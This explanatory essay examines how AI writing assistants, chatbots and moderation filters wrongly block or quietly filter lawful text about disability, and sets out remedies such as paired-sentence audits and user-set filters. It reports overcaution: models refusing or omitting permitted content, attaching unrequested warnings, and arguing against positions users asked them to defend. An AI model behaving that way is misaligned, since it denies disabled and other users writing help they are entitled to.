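Filtering by a writing assistant can be harder to detect than the removal of a published post. When TikTok removes a video, its maker still has a copy and can complain, but a writing assistant can leave material out before anything is published. For example, a man might ask a chatbot for a post about losing his disability benefit after a suicide attempt. If the chatbot writes something sympathetic about financial stress but leaves out the attempt, and he posts that, readers will see an ordinary post. The developer's records would show an answer, not a refusal, and nobody could compare the post with the one he would otherwise have published.

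Search assistants can hide existing writing in much the same way. If someone asks what a psychiatric ward is like and gets a summary of hospital leaflets, patients' blogs are still online, but the reader has no reason to visit them. The bloggers are not told that they were left out. Their only clue would be a drop in visits, which could have many other causes.

The best available evidence on chatbots and free expression comes from Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for freedom of expression. They gave 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects such as politics, human rights and elections, to each of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals were rare, except from Alibaba's Qwen3, and less common than in a similar test in 2024. But most models produced abstract arguments more readily than social media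 posts for the user. The researchers suggest that the models may be more restrictive with text that could reach a wider public.

An AI assistant that is more cautious about writing posts than essays could make it harder for some disabled people to take part in public discussion. A disabled campaigner could get a good essay on why benefits should rise but have trouble getting the same argument as a post. People who can easily write their own posts would lose little, but someone who types with one switch, or who has a condition that makes writing exhausting, may rely on the assistant for every sentence.

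Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also found modest evidence of what they call soft moderation, in which a model supplies arguments against the position it was asked to defend. They studied political controversies in general, so their results do not show whether models treat posts about disability better or worse. Researchers could compare drafts requested with and without a mention of disability, but this would miss users who had stopped asking for drafts.

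### What later models learn from

Posts that platforms delete, and posts that people decide not to write, will be missing from the web pages that developers later collect to train models. Hutchinson and colleagues mention such feedback loops only briefly, as something developers should consider. An experiment by DeepMind's researchers supports part of the loop. When they trained models on web pages filtered with Perspective, the models became worse at predicting text about women and minority ethnic groups. The loop would be complete only if those models' output filled the web and later models learned from it.

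Small losses could add up from one model to the next. Suppose each new model learned only from text written with the previous one, and a filter kept 91% of the text about disability and 97% of everything else each time. If disability began as the subject of 1% of the text, its share would fall to about 0.94% after one round and 0.73% after five.

Real datasets are unlikely to shrink so steadily. Developers can still use old snapshots of Common Crawl, which later filters have not altered, and many people write without an AI assistant. Developers' deliberate choices can also have much larger effects. For example, the preference for educational pages left FineWeb-Edu with almost no African American English.

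Disguised words are easier to recover than missing posts. A model can learn from context that "unalive" refers to suicide, and Wisniak cites research in which GPT-4o decoded up to 98.5% of altered terms when given some context. But a platform could use the same ability to find and remove the disguised posts, forcing their writers to invent new spellings or stop posting.

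## Ways to reduce over-filtering and what they cost

Developers can first correct a filter when they train it. Jigsaw reduced its first classifier's errors by adding harmless text with identity words to the training data. OpenAI later did something similar with its moderation API, and outsiders have tested the result.

### Harmless examples and paired sentences

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the model behind its moderation API. An early version labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. It could also flag "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing those words broke the rules. To correct such errors, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They created hateful examples by filling the gap with a group of people, and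 safe ones by filling it with an object such as a black blanket, so that the model would learn that neither the insult nor the word "black" was hateful by itself.

The team added 69,000 of these examples to about 90,000 public ones. The model's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 means it catches all the hate and flags nothing else. The remedy therefore did more than trade wrongful flags for missed hate. But the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093, so a fix for one category may worsen detection in another. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic helped far more, raising the score for hate to 0.843. Such samples are expensive because a company has to collect what its customers write, mask personal details and pay people to label the text.

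OpenAI warned that it had not removed the bias completely, and that "gay" could still raise a text's score for hate. The audit by Proebsting and colleagues supports the warning. On Jigsaw's template sentences, the speech suppression ratio for OpenAI's flags was 0.1 for non-Christian religions and 0.0 for six other groups, including disabled people. It was 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. At that ratio, sentences with LGBT terms received roughly 70% of the wrongful flags, though they made up only about a fifth of the set. The templates OpenAI describes dealt with hate, whereas the services in the audit tended to flag text about gay and straight people as sexual. The remaining errors may therefore come from a category the templates didn't cover.

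The same API did much worse on longer texts about disability, so the zero for disability is less impressive than it looks. Training on templates evidently taught the model to handle templates, and a developer who tested only on templates would have thought the problem was solved.

Developers can also test a filter with pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, much as Hutchinson and colleagues did with Perspective. Software can generate the pairs, so even a large test takes little effort. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective, on more than 1.3 million generated sentences naming 125 groups. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences, especially for some groups. A developer who switches supplier should therefore repeat the test.

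Some swaps change more than the group a sentence mentions. "The blind man drove the school bus" describes a danger that "The tall man drove the school bus" does not, so a difference in scores may be justified. Simple pairs also leave out posts that quote abuse to complain about it. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that false positives can lead to people being wrongly moderated for reporting or protesting hate speech.

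### Guardrail models that read a policy

If a guardrail model reads a written policy, a developer who learns that the model blocks the word "handicapped" could in principle add a sentence to the policy the same day instead of retraining it.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared such models with others that learn a fixed policy during training. Their company, Reflection, makes Iris, one of the fixed-policy models. The test had 1,716 safe requests, some deliberately borderline, and 1,479 harmful ones. The table includes seven of the nine configurations. Its shares of harmful requests caught are calculated from other figures in the paper.

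| Model | Reads a written policy | Safe requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Computing per item (Iris = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Yes | 4.8% | 65% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 7.7% | 82% | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 8.6% | 87% | 5.3 |
| Shieldstral | Yes | 17.4% | 70% | 2.0 |
| Iris | No | 11.6% | 91% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | No | 5.9% | 50% | 2.8 |
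| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | No | 29.3% | 86% | 2.8 |

Giving a model a policy to read does not guarantee fewer wrongful flags. Shieldstral was given the policy and flagged more than three times as many safe requests as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but caught only slightly more harmful ones. The ranking also changed when the models judged chatbots' answers. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 12.8% of these and Shieldstral 4.5%. Reflection tested its own model, Iris, against its own policy, which gives Iris an advantage. Qwen3Guard follows different rules, so some of its flags may have been correct under them. The results are not broken down by social group.

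Limiting how many safe requests a filter may flag makes it miss more harmful ones. Iris caught 88.6% of harmful requests when it could flag up to 10% of safe ones, and 78.6% when the limit was 5%. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the stricter limit would wrongly flag 4,950 fewer safe requests but let through 100 more harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the 100 are crude jokes, but not if they are attempts to groom children.

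Developers can also set a separate threshold for each category. Iris gives 14 separate scores, and Ovalle and colleagues suggest that developers could choose a different threshold and response for each. A developer might block likely grooming at a low score but answer a worrying message about self-harm and add a helpline banner. With one threshold for all categories, at the 5% limit, Iris caught 88% of grooming requests and 61% of those about chemical weapons, so a single threshold does not protect equally against both. However, each extra threshold needs its own labelled examples, which can be hard to find. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled. Another option is to label some texts "controversial", but *OpenGuardrails* (2025) rejects this because people would have to review them. It lets developers choose the categories and sensitivity thresholds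 instead.

Policies work less well when the right decision depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some Black people, gay people or women have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems agreed poorly with these labellers, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a guardrail model designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

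Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Results improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model, improved the most when its policy explicitly allowed reclaimed language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model was mostly flagging less overall, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

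The community members had an advantage over the systems because they were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A filter usually lacks that information. A company could ask users for it, but disabled people would then have to disclose a disability to the company before they could write "cripple". The test included no disability slurs, so it is unclear whether the models would do better or worse with them.

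Image guardrails have similar trouble with changing rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard scored 100 under one of five policies and zero under three others. Adding "allow healed amputations" to an image policy may therefore have no effect, so the developer would have to test it.

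### A warning or a question instead of a block

A filter can respond to an uncertain case without blocking it. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) looks at how chatbots handle books that people have formally challenged in American libraries, and describes both Western and Chinese companies moving from refusals to warnings. Safe completions, which are based on assessing the answer instead of the request, serve a similar purpose.

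A content warning delays the reader only briefly and leaves the text available. But when a chatbot puts one on every story about a gay teenager, the warning is still insulting because it treats the teenager as a hazard.

Asking a question is better when the user's meaning is unclear. Firefly could have asked whether the user wanted the standard wheelchair symbol, and the user could have answered with one tap. Questions that need a typed reply are slower, and people with bad intentions can lie in response, so such questions suit requests for stickers better than requests about explosives. None of the tests described here measured how many wrongful blocks a question would prevent.

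### Building tests and filters with disabled people

Developers can't count mistakes they don't recognise. *DisaBench*, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2026, is a set of 175 test prompts built with disabled people. More than 100 people took part in five online workshops about what goes wrong when they use AI. Disabled contributors could then veto any category of harm they didn't find meaningful. The 12 categories that remained include dangerous advice, pity, erasure and answers that get worse when a user mentions a disability.

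The prompts are 81 ordinary questions and 94 attempts to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers gave them all to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four people with experience of disability judged the answers, two to each answer, and a fifth person settled disagreements. They classed 23.6% of the answers as harmful, from 16.0% for Phi-4 to 32.0% for Llama. The rate was 37.3% for prompts about sight and 17.5% for those about neurodiversity and learning. Even ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. In one example, a model's answer to a blind person was to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

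OpenAI's moderation API flagged only 1% of the answers that the annotators had judged harmful. The API is designed to detect hate and violence, not bad advice on subjects such as cooking. Making such a filter stricter would therefore block more harmless text about disability while hardly reducing these harms.

*DisaBench* measures harmful answers, not wrongful blocks. A developer could also use its 81 ordinary questions to count refusals, but 81 is too few to be reassuring. Even if the model refused none of them, its true refusal rate for such questions could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. The developer would need to check for both kinds of error, because a model trained to refuse less might give more harmful answers, such as unsafe advice to blind people about hot pans.

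The annotators disagreed about 27% of the answers, and agreed least about pity and erasure. The researchers point out that "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English. A company can't resolve such differences by consulting one group of disabled people and applying that group's preferences worldwide.

Filters that users set themselves give each person more say over what gets blocked. Heung and colleagues showed 23 disabled participants mock-ups of filters for ableist comments. Most preferred to choose which types of abuse to block, such as accusations of faking a disability, rather than move a slider from mild to severe. One woman could joke about patronising comments but felt unsafe when strangers made sexual remarks about her body, a distinction she couldn't make with a single scale of severity.

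Most participants also preferred hiding a comment behind a clickable content warning to removing it. Some wanted to know about death threats so they could protect themselves. Others wanted to report abuse, correct false rumours or use hateful comments in educational videos. Several admitted they would be too curious not to look. Participants mostly disliked having AI rewrite abuse more politely, and one called the result "diet ableism".

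Participants also worried about wrongful blocks. Some disabled people have met others like themselves only online, and one woman feared that a filter would damage those friendships by hiding posts. They suggested exempting chosen accounts, previewing what a filter would remove and adding an undo button. These features would be fairly easy to build. The study tested designs rather than working software, so it provides no error rates.

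Filters that users set for themselves don't stop everyone else on social media from reading the abuse. This matters less in a private chatbot, where the user is the only reader. A user could reasonably allow "cripple" in their own stories without exposing anybody else to it. But choosing settings takes effort, and a company could use those settings as an excuse to leave bad defaults in place.

Consulting people is not very expensive for an AI company. Heung and colleagues paid each participant $60 in gift cards, $1,380 in total. Sign language interpreters and the researchers' time were additional costs.

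### Reasons, appeals and the law

The earlier remedies won't prevent every mistake, so blocked users need a notice that names the category, identifies the word or part of the image that caused the block, and explains how to appeal. Adobe worried that naming words would help people test its rules. A company could withhold details for the most dangerous categories and still tell a user that the word "handicapped" caused the block.

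Appeals cost more, because people must read them. Wisniak notes that human review is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful to the reviewers. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 100,000 requests a day and users appeal 2% of those blocks. At three minutes each, reviewers would need 100 hours a day for those appeals, plus time for appeals against correct blocks. Reviewing a sample would be cheaper, and fixing the cause of one common mistake could prevent thousands of appeals.

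The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes some of these duties. A hosting service, which stores material that users supply, must give reasons when it removes or hides content for breaking its rules, and must say whether software made the decision. All but the smallest online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave the outcome to software alone. Their transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't require separate figures for disabled people or any other group.

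These rules clearly cover a video on TikTok, and probably a picture that a user publishes in an image generator's public gallery. They fit private chatbots badly, because the Act defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, whereas the company's own model generates a chatbot's answer. A user whose request is refused in a private conversation therefore probably isn't entitled to a statement of reasons, although the boundary is open to dispute.

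Disability discrimination law may reach further. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, whether paid or free, which could include chatbots and image generators. A rule that applies to everybody but puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing abuse is a legitimate aim, so a dispute about blocking a word like "handicapped" would probably depend on whether a less restrictive filter would have worked. Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

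The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination by businesses open to the public, but American courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. The EU's directive against disability discrimination applies to employment, which leaves most services to national law.

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate, and a user who sues will struggle to show a pattern without the company's data. It would help if companies published false positive rates by group and gave outsiders access to scores. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders can't calculate some standard measures of accuracy when a closed service doesn't return scores. Disclosure would embarrass companies and might lead to lawsuits, which may be why regulators would have to require it.

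### An audit that a developer could run

A developer could check for unequal treatment with a few thousand requests. To test whether its chatbot wrongly blocks requests about deaf people twice as often as similar requests about others, for example, its staff would write pairs such as "Write a short story about a deaf detective" and "Write a short story about a left-handed detective". The pairs should vary in length and subject and include realistic requests about work, sex, illness and crime, and deaf people should help to write them. Two people would check that the company's written policy allows both requests in each pair, and the developer would then send them through the whole system, including every check on prompts and outputs.

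The number of pairs depends on how often the system wrongly blocks the comparison requests. If that rate is *p* and the doubled rate is *q*, the number of requests needed in each set is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The figure 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a usual rate of 3%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) / 0.0009, or about 746. The results for other rates, rounded up to the nearest ten, are:

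| Usual rate of wrongful blocks | Doubled rate | Requests needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 6% | 12% | 360 |
| 8% | 16% | 260 |

The last three rates are close to those Proebsting and colleagues found for OpenAI, Llama Guard and Claude on longer texts. Testing a chatbot that wrongly refuses only one request in 1,000 would take about 23,500 pairs, though even a doubling of that rate would affect few people.

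Suppose the developer tests 750 pairs of requests and the system blocks 45 of the requests about deaf people and 23 of the others. The first rate is about 1.96 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.2. The developer can also look at the pairs in which the system blocked only one version. If it blocked only the version about deaf people in 37 pairs and only the other version in 15, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 audits. The developer can then examine those 37 requests to find what to fix.

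Testing several groups requires more pairs. With five groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Reducing the risk for each group to 1% raises the number of pairs from 750 to about 1,110 per group, or 5,550 in all. If two people each spend half a minute checking every pair, their combined time is about 93 hours. The developer should keep the results for deaf people, blind people and people with psychiatric conditions separate.

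The audit should also include at least 300 abusive requests aimed at the same groups, enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share caught after the developer loosens the filter. Staff should write new pairs for each later round, because a filter trained on the old ones could handle those correctly and still block a new story about a deaf detective.
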